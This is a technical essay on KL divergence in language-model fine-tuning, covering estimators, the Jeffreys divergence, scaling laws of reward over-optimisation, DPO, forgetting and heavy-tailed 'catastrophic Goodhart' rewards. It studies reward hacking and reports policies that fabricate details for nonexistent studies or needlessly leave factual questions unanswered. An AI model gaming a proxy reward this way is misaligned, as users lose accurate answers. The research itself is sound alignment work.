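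In the three-token example, the first token had a probability of 0.5 after training and 0.25 before. If only one other token is possible at that position, the plain estimate there is 0.69 nats when the model samples the first token and −0.41 nats when it samples the other. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is their average, 0.14 nats, in both cases. At later positions, it can still vary because the preceding tokens are sampled.

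The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain estimate. With GPT-2, it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 nats, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. Samuel and colleagues used it to train a Norwegian model and describe the extra computation as negligible.

All these formulas assume that the tokens are sampled from the trained model's distribution. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction if the tokens come from any other source. An easy way to make this mistake is to sample answers at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, but score them at the normal temperature.

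### A good estimate can be a bad penalty

Training uses the gradient of the KL divergence to determine how to change the model's parameters. Software can differentiate k1, k2 or k3 automatically, but it treats the sampled answers as fixed, so the result leaves out how changing the parameters changes which answers the model gives.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the gradient of k1 averages zero, so adding k1 to the training loss adds noise but no penalty. They also show that the gradient of k3 is that of D(p₀‖p₁), the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and that k2 has the right gradient although its value is biased. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same results and describes k1 as having the "correct value but wrong gradient".

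The noise from k1 can destabilise training. When *A Comedy of Estimators* put k1 in the loss, training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became unstable at two of the penalty strengths tested. Runs that instead subtracted k1 from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, were stable. Using k3 in the reward made training collapse.

A penalty on D(p₀‖p₁) also has a different optimum. Tang and Munos give it as p₁ = β · p₀/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is not an exponential tilt, so the proxy gain is no longer β · J. Solving for r gives a gain of β times the variance of 1/w over trained-model answers. This variance is the chi-squared divergence with p₀ and p₁ exchanged. In the two-answer example, a shift from 50/50 to 75/25 corresponds to a β of 0.75 instead of 0.91.

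Even this is only approximate for answers of many tokens, because the usual token-by-token version of k3 uses preceding tokens sampled from the trained model, whereas D(p₀‖p₁) requires them to be sampled from the base model. To calculate J from a published β and proxy gain, one therefore also needs to know how the penalty was implemented.

### J needs answers from both models

J is the average of log w over the trained model's answers minus its average over the base model's answers. The plain KL estimate gives only the first average. The second requires another set of answers, drawn from the base model and scored by both models. Developers can draw this set once and reuse it for every checkpoint of a training run.

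Schulman's formula can in principle estimate the opposite KL divergence from the trained model's answers alone, by weighting each answer by 1/w. But the largest contributions to this divergence come from answers that the trained model has almost stopped giving, so the sample will rarely contain them.

Sampling from the base model solves that problem, but rare answers can still make the estimate inaccurate. Suppose the base model answers in the wrong language 1% of the time, and training makes those answers less probable by 4 nats per token. For a 500-token answer, −log w is 2,000 nats, so these answers add 20 nats to J. A sample of 100 base-model answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate then omits all 20 nats. If the sample contains two, the estimate includes 40 nats instead of 20.

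The opposite KL divergence, D(p₀‖p₁), is also poor at detecting new behaviour. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates a normally distributed base policy, p₀, and a new policy, p₁, that puts 5% of its probability on a separate cluster six standard deviations away. With only a small shift in the rest of the distribution, both divergences were 0.04 nats. Adding the cluster raised D(p₁‖p₀) to 0.75 nats but D(p₀‖p₁) only to 0.09. Moving the cluster farther away increased D(p₁‖p₀) and left D(p₀‖p₁) almost unchanged. Most of what J adds to the ordinary KL divergence, D(p₁‖p₀), is therefore information about behaviour that the model has given up. The ordinary KL divergence is more relevant for reward models that overrate strange new answers.

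### Nats per token, per answer and per prompt

The KL divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats for a 500-token answer and 200 nats for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. The best-of-n formulas give nats per answer, so a per-token figure has to be converted to nats per answer before the two can be compared.

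Converting divergence per token to divergence per answer depends on how the researcher averaged the per-token figure. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and a log ratio of 5 nats, and another has 900 tokens and a log ratio of 9 nats. The average is 7 nats per answer. Dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.014 nats per token, but averaging the two answers' rates gives 0.03. Multiplying 0.03 by the mean length of 500 tokens would give 15 nats per answer, more than double the correct figure.

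A per-answer figure is an average over prompts, so it also depends on which prompts the researcher chose. A model trained on mathematics may have moved 20 nats on mathematics problems and hardly at all on requests for recipes. Adding up token-level Jeffreys divergences along the trained model's answers does not give the J of whole answers, because one half of J has to be computed along the original model's answers.

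### Divergence that the proxy reward does not explain

The probability of an answer equals the probability of getting its proxy reward, multiplied by the probability of that answer among all answers with the same reward. The log ratio log w therefore has two parts, and averaging them over trained-model answers gives

D(p₁‖p₀) = D(q₁‖q₀) + E₁[D(p₁(·|r)‖p₀(·|r))].

Here q₀ and q₁ are the distributions of the proxy reward before and after training, and p(·|r) is the distribution over answers with reward r. The equation is the chain rule for KL divergence. D(q₁‖q₀) measures how much the reward distribution has shifted. The other term measures how much the model's choice among equally rewarded answers has changed, which contributes nothing to the proxy gain.

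Suppose half of a base model's answers are correct and half are long, and the two properties are independent. After training, 90% are correct and 99% are long, and the properties are still independent. The change in correctness adds 0.53 bits to the KL divergence from the base model, and the change in length adds 0.92. If the proxy rewards only correctness, nearly two-thirds of the 1.45-bit total comes from a change that has no effect on the reward.

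For best-of-n with random tie-breaking and for the exponential tilt, the KL divergence has only the reward part, because both methods multiply the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor. Training can change the relative probabilities of these answers and so add any amount of the other part. This may be one reason why reinforcement learning has a larger KL divergence than best-of-n.

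With a checker that marks answers right or wrong, the split is easy to estimate. If accuracy on a prompt rises from 50% to 90%, the reward part is 0.37 nats. If the total is 10 nats, the remaining 9.63 nats come from changes in how probability is distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones. For a continuous reward, the researcher has to group scores into ranges, which can only lower the reward part. Pooling different prompts lowers it too, so the researcher should do the calculation separately for each prompt.

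Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study models that write out their reasoning before answering. They prove that if only the final answer earns a reward, the divergence from human language has no upper bound, because the reasoning can drift from ordinary language without lowering the reward. They also found that separate training runs from the same starting model on the same data developed different ways of writing. Chance would produce such differences, since the reward was the same in every run.

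Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting this divergence limits the attainable reward, and suggest that better performance may require less readable reasoning. The proof does not establish the second claim. By the chain rule, a model that gives the right answer ever more reliably must diverge from human answers through the reward part alone, even if its correct answers keep the human style. They acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the final answers. Their better evidence is an experiment in which DeepSeek's developers penalised mixed languages to make a model's reasoning more readable, and its performance suffered. The unrewarded part is therefore not always waste, because a real network may be unable to raise its accuracy without also changing how it reasons.

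A change in how often a model gives each of several equally rewarded answers can matter even if it adds few bits of divergence. Huang, Xu and Li argue in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) that common training algorithms concentrate a model on one method of solving each problem. If the base model used four equally successful methods equally often, abandoning three of them would add only two bits. Huang and colleagues link this loss of variety to sudden drops in accuracy late in training, which also occurred in runs with a KL penalty.

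### Drift and the random-reward baseline

Some of the unrewarded divergence comes from chance. A training algorithm sees only a few sampled answers per prompt, and if the better ones happen to be more formal, the update makes formal answers more likely. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses this effect in a model of classification tasks. In that model, the exact gradient leaves a neutral style neutral, but a gradient estimated from samples adds "style noise". Averaging K samples divides the variance of this noise by K. Once chance has created a style preference, later updates to style need not average out to zero.

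Divergence grows much more slowly under random drift than under consistent selection. In the earlier example, 100 updates of 0.005 nats each all pointed the same way and produced a total divergence of 50 nats. If the updates had pointed in independent random directions, the total would have averaged 0.5 nats, which is the sum of the individual updates' divergences. A total far above that sum therefore suggests that training kept moving in a consistent direction, though not necessarily one that the reward favoured.

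*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) finds a similar contrast in the models' parameters. Evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and combine them according to their scores, moved two language models almost exactly as far as a random walk would. GRPO did not follow the random-walk law, and the paper interprets its updates as more targeted. However, distances between parameters do not convert into nats.

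A researcher can build a neutral baseline, like the one in population genetics, by repeating the training run with an uninformative reward, such as a coin flip for each answer, and keeping the base model, prompts, algorithm and number of steps the same. The KL divergence of these runs from the base model shows how far the procedure alone moves a policy. Several runs are necessary because drift varies between them.

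Assigning rewards by coin flip may exaggerate the drift. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. A real checker often produces such groups on very easy or very hard questions, but coin flips almost never do, so with them nearly every group causes an update. Shuffling the actual rewards among the answers to each prompt would avoid this, because it keeps the same set of rewards and removes only their connection to the answers.

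Random rewards can also change behaviour systematically. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained a Qwen mathematics model on coin flips. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, fell steadily with the usual clipping of large updates and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same fall in three model families under symmetric clipping, and also tested biased coins and normally distributed rewards. The baseline therefore includes the algorithm's biases as well as drift, which is appropriate for judging what the reward contributed.

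Accuracy can change too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. The review lists three competing explanations: clipping that amplifies the model's existing tendencies, benchmark questions in its training data, and the strength of the model itself.

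Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show how much such runs vary. They trained a checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 sixteen times on random rewards, using answers written by an earlier checkpoint. Accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points, but the best run reached 80%. Picking the best of the 16 runs by accuracy is a form of best-of-n selection, and it uses the correct answers, which the random rewards did not use. The average and the spread across runs are therefore the relevant figures for a baseline.

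These experiments focus on accuracy and entropy, neither of which determines the KL divergence. The closest measurement of KL under an uninformative signal seems to be a simulation by Tang and Munos. They started a policy some distance from a target and tried to reduce the KL divergence by differentiating k1, whose gradient is zero on average. The divergence grew over time, and they say this was probably because the updates moved the parameters at random. The simulation confirms that noise alone can add KL, but the policy was a small table of probabilities, so the result can't be used to estimate how many of a language model's nats are due to drift.

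## Experiments that plot true reward against KL divergence

Testing whether KL divergence tracks over-optimisation requires measuring the true reward at many points between the base model and a heavily optimised policy. Paying people to judge enough answers at every point would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense with their "gold" reward model, and many later experiments have used their design.

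### A gold reward model in place of people

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. It scored pairs of answers that a language model had written to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The training data showed the proxies only which answer was preferred, as labels from human annotators would.

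Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model. Only one set of PPO experiments used a KL penalty. To make the scores comparable, they set the base model's average to zero and expressed gold rewards in standard deviations.

With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt changes erratically. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes that scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 returned one about potholes that scored 0.55.

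The design leaves out any tendency of human annotators to prefer answers that only appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models resemble one another. A proxy that shares the gold model's mistakes will look more reliable than it would if people judged it.

### The fitted laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d = √KL. The square root is a convenient scale because, with normally distributed rewards and an exponential tilt, the proxy gain is proportional to d. In the experiments, too, proxy scores eventually grew roughly in a straight line with d, although no simple formula fitted them well. The gold reward R did follow simple formulas:

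best-of-n: R = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this β is not the strength of a KL penalty.

The best-of-n law can also be written as α√KL − β · KL. The first term is a gain with diminishing returns, and the second is a loss of β for every nat. The peak comes where one more nat adds as much as it costs. Setting the derivative α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at

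d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β).

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position on the d axis.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β · exp(α/β − 1).

Measured relative to its own peak, each curve has a fixed shape. The table gives the gold gain as a fraction of its maximum.

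| KL relative to KL at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| half | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| equal | 1 | 1 |
| double | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| four times | 0 | 0.61 |
| 7.4 times | −1.95 | 0 |

If the laws hold, a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly. Stopping at half the ideal KL loses 5% to 9% of the gain, and stopping at double loses 8% to 17%. But to use the table, the developer has to know where the peak is, which requires fitting α and β to gold rewards.

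Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They also checked how well the reinforcement-learning formula extrapolates from low to high KL, but they chose that formula after seeing the high-KL data. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

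### What changes the coefficients

Larger proxies performed better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues interpret β mainly as the effect of pushing the policy towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

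More training data also raised gold scores, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

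### Reinforcement learning uses far more KL

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had optimised less than best-of-n and also over-optimised less, and it needed far more KL to reach its peak true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n stays close to the base model, and its KL grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as expected when successive updates keep pointing in the same direction. Some of the extra KL may come from changes to the policy that are unrelated to the proxy reward, which best-of-n avoids.

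When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n were much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach a given gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher than best-of-n's.

Gao and colleagues therefore call KL "an inadequate metric for quantity of (over)optimization". They still consider it useful within one fixed method, where the peaks are consistent, but advise against using it to compare optimisation algorithms. This seems right, and it means that a KL budget that worked for best-of-n can't be relied on for a PPO run.

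Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL. Runs with different penalty strengths followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a stronger penalty only made the run settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, as expected if it brings the policy closer to the exponential tilt, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. The experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

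### Preference training without a reward model

Developers can also train a policy directly on preference data. Under the exponential tilt, the reward is the penalty strength times log w, plus a constant that cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. An algorithm can therefore train the policy to give the preferred answer a higher log w than the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind.

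Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones in the dataset.

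Win rates again rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak KL penalties, most models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. IPO reached lower KL values than the other methods at the same penalty strength and over-optimised less. Correcting for summary length did not remove the decline in win rates.

The reinforcement-learning law from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the best-of-n law plus a constant, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. The experiment therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall as KL increases, but it can't distinguish between the two laws.

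Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model reached much higher KL values under the same settings and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The two findings may be compatible, because in direct preference training one network acts as both policy and reward model, so shrinking the policy also worsens the proxy. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that ordinary KL-penalised training of the largest Pythia model stayed stable while using only a small KL budget, and concludes that workable budgets differ between model sizes. A budget found on a small model may therefore not suit a larger one.

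### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model in which answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are suitable for a given prompt.

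The first limit is the ceiling for light-tailed rewards. The second follows from the number of answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of the answers it has data on. The expected maximum of normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

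Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM). If the constant of proportionality is 1, doubling the preference data raises the budget by one bit.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts from a 4-billion-parameter policy, applied best-of-n and exponential tilts to these samples, and recorded the highest average gold gain for each proxy.

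For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference from √log M. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better. Tilts gave almost the same results as best-of-n. The evidence that peak gain grows very slowly with data is strong, but the exact formula is less certain.

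The budget rule has weaker support, because the fits concern the height of the peak and the rule concerns the KL at which the peak occurs. The theory also doesn't predict that true reward falls after the peak. Its constructed proxy is the expected true reward given the data, so the average proxy reward equals the average true reward under every policy, and extra KL may fail to raise true reward but never lowers it. The model leaves out the systematic errors that a real proxy makes.

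### Reward models compared at the same KL

The KL divergence of best-of-n depends on n and hardly at all on the proxy, so experimenters can hold KL fixed, change the proxy reward model and see how much the gold reward varies. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) did this with 1- to 2-billion-parameter policies and proxies from three model families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo. Their gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. They drew 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and put all rewards on a common scale, using standard deviations over a shared set of reference answers.

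The main measure is the unmatched share, the fraction of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not match. If the proxy rises by one standard deviation and the gold reward by 0.6, the unmatched share is 0.4. The share exceeds one if the gold reward falls. At n = 64, the average share over all nine pairings of policy and proxy family depended strongly on how much data the proxies were trained on. The divergences in the table come from the best-of-n formulas.

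| Comparisons used to train the proxy | Unmatched share | KL (nats) | J (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 62 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 62 |
| 80,000 | 0.17 | 3.2 | 62 |

The policy families differed little at each data size. Wang and colleagues write that all reward models "face the same optimization pressure at a given n". If so, the same pressure can waste 17% or 42% of the proxy gain, depending on the proxy.

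Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen and Llama policies with reinforcement learning, using proxies of equal accuracy and a KL penalty of 0.005. KL rose so quickly that a pilot run passed 4 nats before its first scheduled evaluation. They then evaluated every ten steps and compared both methods at 4 nats, close to the highest KL that best-of-256 can reach.

| Policy and proxy | Best-of-n, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, 4 nats | Reinforcement learning, end of training |
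|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama, Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama, Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

At 4 nats, reinforcement learning had a smaller unmatched share in three of the four pairings, and the difference in the fourth was within the margin of error. A negative share means that the gold reward rose more than the proxy. These results fit the earlier finding that reinforcement learning over-optimises more slowly per nat, but the share varies so widely between pairings that the method and the KL together are not enough to predict it.

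By the end of training, the Qwen policies had reached KL divergences of 112 and 119 nats, and the Llama policies 179 and 261. The gold reward had levelled off without falling substantially; its largest drop from the peak was 0.10 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, but their evidence is weak. In one exploratory run with a looser penalty, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations, which is within the range of the main runs.

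The two Qwen policies ended with similar KL divergences and similar unmatched shares but had learned opposite faults, a difference that neither KL nor the average gold reward would have shown. The policy trained on the Qwen proxy invented details when answering 97% of questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. The one trained on the Llama proxy did so for only 17%, but it left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

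*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard reward model with one designed to stop superficial features such as length from influencing the score. A standard reward model multiplies many internal features by weights and adds up the results. The new model allows only non-negative features and weights, encourages most of them to be close to zero, and treats both as uncertain. On a set of difficult comparisons, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for the new one.

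They trained each proxy on 40,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n for n from 1 to 405, which corresponds to 0 to 5 nats. On answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the standard reward model gave the largest proxy gain but the lowest gold score, and the new model gave the highest gold score. KL was the same for every method at each n, so a developer could not have used it to choose between them, and choosing by proxy gain would have selected the worst. However, the gold model learned from the same collection of preferences as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors.

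### Verifiable rewards and the loss of other abilities

If a program can check the answers, the reward may be accurate for the task, but training can still damage abilities the task does not test. Several recent papers plot this damage, usually called forgetting, against KL divergence.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared reinforcement learning (GRPO, with a reward for success and no KL penalty) with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. They tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier ability.

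They attribute the difference to the KL divergence D(p₀‖p₁), measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment it explained 96%, with both training methods on the same curve. Measures such as the size of the change in the model's parameters did not track forgetting consistently.

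The image experiment also included a test that goes beyond correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing, and trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. The network could label an even digit with any even number and still be right, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. They calculated which of these policies had the lowest KL divergence from the original network and used that policy to generate labels for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less about clothing than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on the policy the network ends up with than on the algorithm that produced it.

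*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relation when it estimated the same direction of KL for several models, methods and datasets. A larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. The correlation between KL and the loss on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only 27% of the variation.

Theory gives a guarantee only if the divergence is measured on the tasks at risk. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average score on a held-out task, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most the average of √(2 · KL) over that task's prompts. Mroueh's bound is half as large, but it still allows a change of 0.5 at 0.5 nats and any change above 2 nats. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that a KL penalty on the current task protects an earlier one only if the two tasks' data are sufficiently similar. The success of the new-task divergence in *RL's Razor* is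 therefore an empirical regularity that could fail for a model that changes little on mathematics problems but a lot on requests for advice.

### What plotting against J would change

For best-of-n, replacing KL with the Jeffreys divergence J only stretches the horizontal axis. Both increase with n, so the points stay in the same order and the gold reward peaks at the same n and height. For example, if the peak is at 4 nats of KL, n is about 147 and J is about 145 nats.

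The stretched axis would be less convenient. J is close to n when n is large, so the best-of-n law becomes roughly

R = α√(log J − 1) − β(log J − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data that extend to a J of 998 nats, then tested it up to 59,998 nats. On a linear J axis, the original data would occupy the first 1.7% of the plot. J would also be the same for a good proxy and a bad one at the same n, as in the n = 64 table, where all three rows have a J of 62 nats.

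For exponential tilts with normally distributed rewards, J is twice the KL divergence, so changing the axis is even simpler. But two checkpoints of a trained policy can have the same KL and different values of J, so using J could change the comparison between reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and might even reverse it. If the two directions of KL were equal, a trained policy with a KL of 50 nats would have a J of 100, only a tenth of the J of best-of-1,000. Best-of-n would then appear to apply more optimisation. This reversal would come mostly from how completely best-of-n eliminates poor answers, and would not show that J predicts the gold reward any better.

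No study appears to have plotted true reward against the Jeffreys divergence (J). Rafailov and colleagues came closest, by plotting win rates against each half of J separately. For D(p₀‖p₁), they used the average of −log w over the preferred answers in a held-out dataset, reasoning that the base model had learned to imitate such answers. Against this measure, the win rate rose and then fell much as it did against the usual KL. It would probably do the same against J, so there is little reason to expect J to improve the prediction in that experiment.

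Sessa and colleagues used J as a training objective, but *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that J's steep slope can cause overly aggressive updates even when J is finite.

J is more promising as a measure of forgetting than of over-optimisation, because one of its two terms, D(p₀‖p₁), reflects behaviour the model has given up. But the results in *RL's Razor* support using that term alone, and adding the other might not help. A direct test would compare checkpoints with equal KL but different J, trained by the same method against the same proxy, and check whether their gold rewards or their losses on other tasks differ.

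## When a small divergence hides a large reward error

A policy can earn a very high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base model stays close to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such policies exist whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are far more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. If the heavy tail comes only from the proxy's errors, these policies gain almost nothing in true reward.

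### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no KL

The proof picks a high reward threshold t and raises the total probability of answers that score above it, for example to 10/t. All other answers become slightly less likely, in equal proportion. Because the favoured answers all score more than t, the average reward rises by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) · log[(10/t)/P(r > t)],

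where P(r > t) is the probability that an answer from the base model scores above t.

As the threshold t rises, the policy moves less probability, but onto rarer answers. For a heavy-tailed reward, −log P(r > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the drop in probability moved outweighs the added rarity, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The table compares the KL divergence, in nats, for a heavy tail and an exponential one.

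| Threshold t | Probability above t after the change | KL if P(r > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(r > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00029 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, no policy can gain 10 points with a KL divergence below 7.6 nats, which is the divergence of the exponential tilt. With the heavy tail, the same construction can gain 10, a thousand or a million points with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

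The average true reward hardly changes. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian, the ceiling for light-tailed rewards limits the change to 0.024 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 0.00029 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any other light-tailed true reward, the change also tends to zero as the divergence does. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since the policy ends up about as good as the base model.

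The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together under a KL penalty. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalised objective has no maximum, because the normalising constant Z of the exponential tilt is infinite for every β. Real language models have a limit on answer length, so the number of possible answers is finite and their rewards are bounded. The theorem matters for them only if the rewards look heavy-tailed over a wide enough range.

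Developers can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose reward is its profit. If the developers clip large profits and losses, the agent has no reason to prefer a moderately large loss to a huge one.

### When light tails help

Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward V and an independent error X. The tilt's weight, exp((V + X)/β), then splits into one factor for V and one for X, so optimising the proxy raises the true reward exactly as much as optimising the true reward itself would at the same β. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if V has no upper limit and both V and X have light tails, weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

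Their theorem includes exponential tails in its definition of light, but it requires tails that fall off faster than exponentially. If the error X is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and the true reward V with mean 0.5, the average error grows without limit as β falls towards 1, while the average true reward only rises from 0.5 to 1. There is no optimal policy below β = 1.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues construct a proxy whose error averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large errors. As the score threshold for keeping an answer rises, the average true reward of the kept answers levels off at 1 (the paper gives the limit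 as 0), even though much better answers exist.

Selection by threshold also fails when the error is independent but has a much heavier tail than the true reward. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its value under the base model, because a very high score is almost always due to an extreme error. The gain in true reward vanishes here as it does in the first construction, although the KL divergence grows without limit here and tends to zero there.

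### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Rewards looked approximately normal for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

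A sample of 16,000 texts provides little evidence about texts that the model writes once in a billion attempts, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence they found had a log probability of about −1,340 nats under the Llama model. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Keeping only the best-scoring texts would gain far more reward at the same KL divergence.

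This is reasonable evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for those two models. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed. Light tails also did not prevent ordinary over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall when they optimised proxies of the same general kind, and Kwa and colleagues attribute this fall to errors that depend on the true reward.

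### Two changes that the Jeffreys divergence misjudges

J can miss a rare, badly overrated answer just as KL does, because the direction it adds hardly responds to new behaviour. Suppose a set of flawed answers has a probability of e^(−100) under the base model, and training raises it to 0.1%. The density ratio w of these answers is about 10⁴⁰, and log w is 93 nats. In nats,

D(p₁‖p₀) = 0.001 × 93.09 + 0.999 × log 0.999 = 0.092,

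D(p₀‖p₁) ≈ −log 0.999 = 0.001,

J = 0.093.

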